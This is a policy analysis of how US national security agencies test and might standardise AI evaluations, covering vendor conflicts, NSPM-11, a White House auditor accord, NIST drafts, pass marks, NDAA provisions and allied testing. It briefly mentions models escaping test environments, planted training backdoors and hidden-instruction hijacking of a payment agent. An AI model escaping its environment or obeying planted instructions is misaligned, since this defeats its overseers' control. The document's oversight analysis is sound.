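In February 2024 the CDAO hired Scale AI to develop a framework for testing large language models for military use. The one-year contract included writing test questions on military subjects. Scale's main business was preparing training data for the companies that build such models, and it also sold its own AI products to the military. In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 percent of Scale.

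None of this shows that Scale's tests were biased. But a company in that position might hesitate to embarrass a large customer, and its staff may know hidden questions that would help a developer. The department could limit the risk by keeping the final questions to itself and having its own staff write some of them. If one vendor's model then scored 90 percent on the contractor's questions and 70 percent on the department's, while its rivals scored about the same on both, the department should investigate the gap.

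Vendors also decide much of what testers can see. Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the military mostly rents its AI, which limits its ability to oversee the models and the data behind them. Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, which US forces use for targeting, even though taxpayers funded its development. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an Air Force response to GAO's survey included a complaint that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Without that information, testers can count a model's mistakes but may never learn what caused them.

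NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system their people depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps testers because the version in use should remain the one they tested. But approving an update does little good unless somebody tests it first, and the 30-day rule pushes the department to accept updates quickly.

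Even a well-run test can have little effect when the government depends on the vendor. The administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, but eight months later Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for the company's models. If the Pentagon has trouble removing a model it no longer wants, a bad test result may not persuade it to stop using a model it likes.

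### Do only the companies have the skills?

AI companies employ many of the leading specialists, own the computers and know how they trained their models. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the US government is one of the biggest buyers of AI, but didn't design it, couldn't reproduce it and would struggle to give it up. This could suggest that government testers can do little more than check the companies' work.

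But testing a model takes different knowledge from building one. The brigade's analysts could list the ten facts a summary must contain without knowing how to train a model, and the model's developer could not have written that list. Government staff can also compete on technical work. Red-teamers at British and American public institutes raised the success rate of hijacking attacks from 11 to 81 percent.

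The argument from skills is stronger for questions about a model's internals. Without the developer's records, for example, it is very hard to investigate whether someone planted a backdoor during training. That is a reason to write access into contracts, and perhaps to have company engineers present during testing, but someone other than the developer can still decide what the results mean.

Nguyen concludes that the government must build the means to verify the technology, including independent evaluation, computing power and specialist staff. Toh and Mullins want it to go further and regain the ability to develop and maintain parts of its AI, particularly the data systems, though they accept that this will cost more at first.

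Hiring testers is the difficult part. NSPM-11 directs agencies to use special pay and hiring powers, and calls for a reserve of AI experts outside government who could help when needed. The reserve could bring in scarce skills quickly, but many of its members would presumably work for the companies whose models need testing, so it would need strict rules about who may evaluate which models.

### Auditors under the White House accord

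A different kind of outside tester should appear soon. In an accord signed at the White House on September 29, 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) promised to have outsiders assess their safeguards. On December 3 they agreed on deadlines with the administration. By December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

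The controls are meant to ensure that models do not get into digital systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The summer's escapes from test environments made this problem plain. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The order of the dates is also awkward, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against, and its board committee may meet before the auditor has found anything.

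The company chooses the auditor, writes the internal standards and has its own board review the outcome. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That summary may be slightly unfair, because an auditor with good access could learn things that an agency testing the finished product would not, such as how often managers overrode a safety control to meet a launch date.

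The accord does not define who may do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. A firm could help design a company's controls and then judge them. It could also accept a narrow assignment, so that a favourable report covering only chatbots reassures customers who are buying agents. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and might profit from stricter qualifications, but the gap is real. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but the law restricts what else those auditors may sell to a client, and a regulator inspects their work.

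An agency can still get some use from these audits if it asks which model version the auditor examined and what the assignment excluded. The audits cover a company's safety controls, so they won't show whether the model can summarise patrol reports.

### The proposed test range

In NSPM-11, the White House also ordered only a plan for a national security AI test range. A computing roadmap due by September 3, 2026, was to include the range, subject to congressional funding. As of early December, the government did not appear to have announced a site, an operator or a budget.

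Shared test facilities are a good idea, especially for small programmes that can't afford their own isolated network, decoys and staff to attack a model. Suppose a facility costs $5 million to set up, and 40 programmes each need one for three weeks a year. Separate facilities would cost $200 million. Three shared ones would cost $15 million and could handle all 120 weeks of testing, with some time left for repairs and repeat tests. Programmes could also test models on secret material there without giving that material to the vendor.

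The range's independence would depend on who runs it. If the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering ran it, the same official would oversee both the range and rapid adoption. The NSA has the secure facilities, but it already helps write the test methods and decides which models count as covered frontier models. The operational test office has the strongest legal independence, but it has only 45 staff and would need many more. Whoever runs the range, a programme manager could still set aside a bad result unless Congress or the Secretary required the operators to send their reports to someone outside the programme.

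## Can these evaluations be standardised?

Staff at a test range shared by 40 programmes would need to know which parts of a test they could reuse for every customer and which they would have to redesign each time. A standard could cover terminology, process, reporting, test methods, test data or pass marks. People who disagree about standardising AI tests are often thinking of different items on this list. Agreeing on terminology mostly takes patience, but a universal pass mark would do harm.

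### One model, two pass marks

In a hypothetical example, a government buys a model that translates between English and another language. An intelligence office uses it to sort captured documents, and a linguist reads the original of anything that looks important. An army field hospital uses the same model to tell local patients how to take their medicine. Testers try the model on 1,000 sentences, and it changes the meaning of 30, or 3 percent.

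That is more than good enough for the intelligence office. If an important document contains five sentences that would each catch the linguist's attention, the linguist would miss it only if the model got all five wrong. Even at a 20 percent error rate, that would happen with only about one important document in 3,100 (0.2^5), assuming the errors are independent. In the hospital, one wrong sentence could hurt somebody. If each patient gets ten sentences of instructions, a 3 percent error rate means that 26 percent of patients get at least one wrong sentence (1 − 0.97^10). To bring that down to 1 percent, the hospital needs an error rate of about 0.1 percent.

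The two pass marks therefore differ by a factor of 200. In practice errors cluster, since the model could get all five sentences wrong in a document full of unfamiliar slang, so the intelligence office should require an error rate below 20 percent, but the gap would still be very large. With a single pass mark of 2 percent for both, the office would have to reject the model even though it could use it safely. The hospital could accept a slightly better model, and almost one patient in five would get a wrong instruction.

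The pass mark also determines how large the test has to be. By the rule of three, the hospital needs about 3,000 error-free sentences, so even a perfect score on the 1,000-sentence test would not be enough.

| Element | Could one standard cover both uses? | For the translation model |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Yes | Both mean the same thing by "an error that changes the meaning" |
| Process | Mostly | Define the use, choose the data, test, and retest after updates |
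| Reporting | Mostly | Model version, number of sentences, errors of each kind, uncertainty |
| Test methods | Partly | Bilingual graders mark sentences for both, but only the hospital needs trials with patients |
| Test data | Rarely | Captured documents for one, medical instructions for the other |
| Pass marks | No | Somewhere below 20 percent for one, 0.1 percent for the other |

A standard can still cover how an organisation chooses its pass mark. It could require the hospital to estimate the harm from each kind of error, set the mark before anyone sees the results, and record who set it.

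Standardising how results are reported would probably help most for the least effort. Suppose a chatbot gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and 50 wrong, and declines to answer the other 150. Its vendor can truthfully say that it is 80 percent accurate, that 94 percent of its answers are right, or that it avoids mistakes 95 percent of the time. Requiring every report to give all three counts would let buyers compare products and would add almost no work for the vendor.

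Test methods are harder to standardise, as the history of machine translation shows. For many years researchers mostly used a score called BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that a machine's translation shares with a human's. In 2018 Matt Post showed that teams were preparing their text differently before counting, which could move the score by as much as 1.8 points, more than many of the improvements they were reporting. A shared program that does the counting the same way for everyone largely solved this problem. But a translation that drops "not" from "do not take with alcohol" can still get a high BLEU score, however consistently people calculate it.

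### NIST's zero draft

NIST is trying to start an international standard on AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Standards bodies usually work by consensus among experts, which can be slow and leaves out people who can't attend years of meetings. In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", which are thorough proposals that a standards body can take up and change. For each topic, NIST publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft, revises it after more comments and submits it to a standards body.

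The TEVV draft will go to INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector that represents the United States on SC 42. SC 42 is the AI subcommittee of two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. If INCITS/AI proposes the draft and SC 42 accepts it, NIST expects to have no more influence over the text from then on than a typical contributor.

In July 2025 NIST published an outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, with five clauses and two appendices. After short clauses on scope and references, the document would define its terms, explain how testing, evaluation, verification and validation relate to one another, and describe their limits. The last clause would cover how organisations turn broad aims into measurable requirements and give assessors enough money, support and independence. The appendices would contain worked examples and a catalogue of methods,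 which NIST describes as "necessarily incomplete".

The main text would prescribe no methods. NIST's stated reason is that the field is developing too fast, but the outline also describes a trade-off between reliability and validity that would remain even if the field stopped changing. A test is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Testers can often make a test more reliable by replacing a broad idea, such as user satisfaction, with something a computer can count. But the count may leave out much of what they wanted to know, as BLEU does with the missing "not", and a standard that required the count would force testers to accept that loss.

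NIST similarly warns against testing only a model and reporting the result as the security of the whole system, because this leaves out the infrastructure the model runs on. NIST also accepts that TEVV may never fully settle some questions, such as whether a system behaves ethically.

The most useful part of the outline may be its list of what a test report should contain. Testers would state what they could and could not measure, how accurate the results are, how far they generalise, which conditions affected them, and how they might change over time. They would also explain their choices. For the translation model, testers might report that all 1,000 sentences came from typed documents, that they did not test handwriting, and that the score applies only until the vendor's next update. The hospital would then know what it still had to test.

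NIST chose two topics for the pilot, TEVV and public documentation of models and datasets, and work on TEVV is behind. NIST released a full draft on documentation in July 2026 and took comments until September 16. The TEVV outline was still the only version on the project's page on July 30, 2026, a year after it appeared. Dunietz, who leads NIST's group on AI standards, says in the 2026 slides *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that the team is working on concrete text. An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, so an international standard based on this work probably won't exist before 2030.

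### What the commenters wanted

Four organisations that commented on the outline supported the project but disagreed about how much the standard should contain. TechNet (2025), an association of technology executives, welcomed NIST's decision not to mandate methods. It asked NIST to make red-teaming a core step for high-risk systems, publish a library of mathematically defined metrics, and add a scale for the severity of faults. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) also wanted a severity scale and red-teaming in the main text, and stressed that standards should be voluntary. The two letters have the same date and make many of the same requests, so together they are little more evidence of support for those requests than one letter would be.

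TechNet's position is consistent, because it would let each organisation choose metrics from the library. But optional metrics can become compulsory in practice, because a contracting officer with no background in statistics will tend to ask for whatever number is in the standard.

The request about red-teaming is stronger, because a process for high-risk systems is incomplete if it never requires anyone to search for failures. NIST has good reason to be wary of the term "red-teaming", which people use inconsistently, and most specific methods would go in its appendix. But it could still require a search for failures in the main text and let testers choose the technique.

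To rate severity, TechNet suggests adapting the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security engineers use to score software flaws from 0 to 10. But the harm an AI flaw can cause depends heavily on what the system can do. A hidden instruction that works on the army depot's payment agent can divert $40,000, while the same instruction in a chatbot that only gives opening hours might produce a rude reply. The software scale lets users adjust a score for their own circumstances, and an AI version would have to rely on that adjustment much more.

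The Frontier Model Forum asked for separate guidance on general-purpose models because their abilities and risks are hard to specify in advance. It also asked for different approaches to testing models and finished systems, and for clearer treatment of "marginal risk", the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. A field hospital could use the same idea to check whether the translation model makes fewer dangerous errors than a phrasebook or a telephone interpreter.

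Separate guidance seems justified, since the Pentagon's main manual on AI testing leaves out generative models. But the Forum recommends its own reports as a basis for that guidance, and large AI companies support the Forum. If NIST agreed, those companies would have a large part in writing the methods others use to judge their products. NIST should at least get comparable advice from people who buy the models.

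Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million public AI models, argued that TEVV is only one kind of evaluation. It also wanted NIST to cover benchmarking, open-ended exploration and studies of a system's real-world effects. The dispute is partly about words, because NIST's definition of evaluation is broad enough to include all of these.

Hugging Face's comments on measurement are more substantial. It wants the standard to treat leaked benchmark questions as a threat to validity and to include criteria for retiring a benchmark once most models get nearly everything right. It cites analyses in which about 3 percent of benchmark questions could be retrieved from public sources, and performance fell by 15 percent once the leak was removed. Three percent of the questions can't explain a 15 percent fall in the whole score, so the fall presumably applies only to those questions. The total would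 then fall by about half a point. Leaks into training data can be much larger and are harder to detect.

Hugging Face also asked for accepted thresholds for the quality of the tests themselves. For example, a standard might require two graders, working separately, to agree on at least 90 percent of the sentences before a translation score counts. This threshold applies to the test rather than the model, and it could reasonably be the same for the intelligence office and the hospital.

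### Benchmark guidance and ISO standards

NIST's January 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmarks takes an approach similar to that of the TEVV outline. It covers three stages: deciding what to measure and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It doesn't specify which benchmark an agency should use or what score it should require. NIST's evaluation platform, whose launch Kelley (2026) covered in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, goes further by fixing the data and the scoring rule, but only for one narrow task at a time.

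ISO and IEC already have several relevant standards. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and division of responsibilities. An auditor can certify a company against it, but the certificate only shows that the company has a management system. It doesn't show that the company's products work, so the vendor of the translation model could be certified even if the model's output misled a quarter of the hospital's patients.

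Other documents deal more directly with testing. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, covers how to measure the performance of classification models, and the 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. SC 42 is also producing a series on testing AI, numbered 42119, with a part on red-teaming. These documents can help two laboratories calculate a figure in the same way, but the buyer still has to decide whether the figure is good enough.

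NIST modelled its outline on ISO/IEC 42001 and a software testing standard, and took several definitions from other ISO documents. This makes testers less likely to end up with two incompatible vocabularies, though the Pentagon's use of "validation" shows that such differences can persist.

### What US law requires

Congress and the President have not waited for an international standard. They have ordered at least three separate sets of standards for national security agencies:

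| Deadline | Requirement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | The Pentagon sets up a team to develop an assessment framework | Section 1533 |
| October 3, 2026 | Officials submit standard test methods for national security | NSPM-11 |
| January 1, 2027 | The Pentagon names lead organisations for different uses of AI | Section 1533 |
| June 1, 2027 | The team finishes the framework | Section 1533 |
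| January 1, 2028 | The Pentagon finishes assessing its major AI systems | Section 1533 |
| None | The intelligence agencies' chief AI officer sets testing standards | Section 6603 |

Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act is the most ambitious attempt at standardisation; the full text is in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). The head of the CDAO leads a team that must write performance standards, documentation requirements and testing procedures. The team must also set levels of assessment according to the risk of each use. That would suit the translation model, because the hospital's use could get a stricter assessment than the intelligence office's.

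The law lists the team's members, including technology chiefs, the officials who run acquisition for each service, and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. It doesn't list the operational test office. The Secretary may add other members and should add that office, since it has the most experience of judging whether systems work for the people who use them.

*The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), criticises the section's vague terms and its timetable. A vendor that replaces its model every two months would go through about 12 versions between the law's enactment in December 2025 and the deadline for the assessments. The law requires the Secretary to brief Congress after each step, but not to announce anything to the public.

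Basumallik and colleagues also object to the definition of a major AI system, which requires at least 500 users a year within the department. A tool that 40 doctors use to instruct patients would be exempt from the compulsory assessment, while a memo-writing assistant with thousands of users might not be. Some limit is necessary because nobody could assess every spreadsheet with a model inside it, but the number of users is a poor measure of the harm a system can do. The framework's own risk levels would be a better measure.

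Section 6603 applies only to the intelligence agencies. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, their chief AI officer, or another official the Director of National Intelligence names, must set standards for testing "in proportion to risk". These include benchmarks for common uses such as machine translation, object detection and object recognition. Those are good places to start, because people can usually agree on whether a photograph contains a truck. The benchmarks are also supposed to cover "appropriateness" and "lawfulness", which depend much more on who is using the system and why.

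If the intelligence office in the example belongs to one of these agencies, its translation model comes under section 6603, while the hospital's comes under the Pentagon's rules. The office and the hospital should have different pass marks, but using different definitions of a translation error would be wasteful. Neither section requires the two groups to agree on a shared definition.

NSPM-11 could help here because its test methods are for national security agencies generally. The White House asked for methods that cover "conformity verification" (checking that a system meets its requirements) and maintaining high-security systems after they enter service. The President's science and technology adviser and the National Cyber Director review the methods. The memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate", so the methods may already exist but not have been shown to vendors or allies.

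The Council on Foreign Relations observes that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. The CDAO's means are limited. Oliverio reported that its Responsible AI Division had staff in only three of its ten posts in February.

### The 2027 defence bill

The next defence bill could add more requirements. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on June 4, 2026, by 44 votes to 12 (MeriTalk). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate's committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On December 8, Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House committee had released a final text. Congress had not yet passed it.

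In a May draft published in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, lawmakers on a House subcommittee tried to combine speed with testing. One section would have the CDAO create a process for putting new AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of public release. The process would include adversarial testing and a register of each system's versions and performance, and it would have to comply with all existing test and evaluation rules. The 30 days are an objective, not a strict deadline, so both requirements could be met, but the draft has no rule for which takes priority when a test takes 60 days.

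Another section of the draft would require testing in proportion to risk for autonomous weapons and for AI that materially influences decisions about using force. This would include software that recommends targets, which the current directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover.

The draft would also create a programme for reporting AI incidents, including near misses. The House Armed Services Committee defined an incident to include a serious loss of performance in realistic conditions. A common definition is a modest form of standardisation, but it would let the department count failures across hundreds of systems and see which failures its tests had missed.

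The final text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on a repository of test facilities and regional test hubs. In the May draft, the repository would list government, university and commercial sites that the department and its partners could use. A small programme could then find a suitable site instead of building one. But programmes that use the same site also need similar methods for their results to be comparable.

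### Britain, NATO and Canada

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on "dependable AI", in November 2024. It deals mainly with process and responsibility. Teams must consider ethics, safety and legal duties throughout a system's life, and each part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for AI. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

JSP 936 builds on the British practice of asking for a safety case, a kind of assurance case that covers one use in one environment. The hospital and the intelligence office would each write a safety case for the translation model, and both could cite the same laboratory results. Separate cases handle differences in context better than a common score does, but they are harder to compare than scores.

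In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI, including reliability, traceability and the ability to switch a system off. In February 2023 its review board for data and AI began work on a certification standard to help members and companies show that a system meets those principles. The board hoped to finish by the end of that year. NATO does not appear to have published a completed standard, although its revised 2024 AI strategy called for a testing network across the alliance.

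NATO has detailed standards for other equipment. Under its standard for armoured vehicles, for example, a vehicle at protection level 4 must stop a 14.5-millimetre armour-piercing round fired from 200 metres, and every member can test that with the same ammunition. A certificate of responsible AI would have to cover properties that nobody can test so directly, which probably explains some of the delay.

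A civilian scheme in Canada standardises how strict the safeguards should be. Under the country's directive on automated decisions, in force since 2019, a department answers a questionnaire about a planned system, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. Systems at the two lower levels can make decisions without direct human involvement, while a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels. The level also affects how much outside review the system needs and what the department must tell the public.

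The scheme is easy to apply and makes departments think about harm before they build anything, but it has a weakness at the boundaries between levels. A department can deduct 15 percent from its impact score if its planned safeguards earn at least 80 percent of the available points. A benefits system with an initial score of 55 percent would then fall from the third level to the second, and a person would no longer have to make the final decision. The department answers the questions about its own project, so it has some reason to be generous. The questionnaire also sets no minimum accuracy, so two systems at the same level could have very different error rates.

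### Could allies accept each other's results?

Allies already recognise each other's evaluations of some security products. Under an arrangement called the Common Criteria, about 30 countries recognise certificates for products such as firewalls and smart cards, so a company doesn't need a separate evaluation in each country. In 2014 the members narrowed the arrangement, and they now generally recognise certificates only up to a fairly low level of scrutiny, unless the product meets requirements that the members have written together. Even for ordinary software, governments were reluctant to rely on a foreign laboratory for the most demanding evaluations.

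A further difficulty with AI is that a test result from one country may not apply in another. Suppose Norway wants the scouts' drone that the US Army tested. The Army's report gave separate recall figures for vehicles on roads (97 percent), under trees (85 percent) and under camouflage nets (71 percent). If Norway expects 50 percent of enemy vehicles to be under trees, 40 percent under nets and 10 percent on roads, it can calculate an expected recall of about 81 percent without flying the drone. It would still have to test the drone over snow, which the Army's data didn't include.

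Norway can therefore use the Army's measurements without accepting the Army's decision. This works only if testers report results by condition, define the conditions in the same way and state exactly which version they tested. Agreement on these requirements is feasible because they concern terms and reporting.

Allies could standardise their evaluations while keeping their test data secret. The vendor could supply the model to each country's laboratory, which would run it on its own pictures and share only the scores. NIST has tested face recognition software in a similar way for years. Some scores would still be secret, because a table of the conditions in which a drone fails would be very useful to an enemy.

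Allies would also need confidence in one another's laboratories. ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for the competence of test laboratories, could be a starting point. But even close partners can get different results, as the two scores for GLM-5.2 on browser attacks suggest. Allies should test the same model in several laboratories to see how much the results vary before they rely on each other's figures.

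US law makes a limited start by requiring the framework under section 1533 to include procedures for the Pentagon to use assessments by other American agencies. ETO AGORA's copy of the law has no similar provision for allies, though the team may add other elements to the framework.

### Are standards worth having now?

The differences between the hospital and the intelligence office are a strong argument against standardising pass marks and most test data, but a weak one against standardising terms and reports. Differences in context make good reporting more important, because a buyer with an unusual use needs to see how the test conditions compare with its own.

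Doubts about benchmarks are more serious. If a benchmark measures what a model has memorised instead of its ability, making it compulsory would spread the mistake to every agency and give vendors a reason to train models for the benchmark. A standard can reduce this danger by requiring evidence that a test predicts performance in use. For the translation model, that could mean checking whether higher-scoring models cause fewer misunderstandings with patients.

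Some parts of a standard go out of date much faster than others. A set of test questions can become useless within months if it leaks, but the Pentagon's idea of operational testing has lasted for more than 40 years. It therefore makes sense to put terms and reporting rules in a formal standard and keep test data in a separate collection that a smaller group can update quickly.

The harm from having no standard is harder to see, because it is spread over many small programmes. The Air Force had long experience of testing aircraft but still had no standard process for testing AI in 2023, when the National Academies recommended putting a senior official in charge of such testing. Without a standard process, each programme has to invent its own tests, and an experienced vendor can steer an inexperienced buyer towards tests that its product passes.

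Programmes also can't combine their results unless they classify errors the same way. Three field hospitals that each tested the same version of the translation model on 1,000 different medical sentences could together reach the 3,000 they need. But if one counts a wrong dose as a meaning-changing error and another counts it as a spelling mistake, the combined figure would be meaningless.

A bad standard could still be worse than none, particularly if officials treat a certificate as a reason not to test with their own users. That risk is greatest for pass marks and smallest for rules on reporting. The Pentagon could start using new contracts now to require vendors to report the model version, the test conditions and every kind of error, without waiting for the framework due in June 2027.
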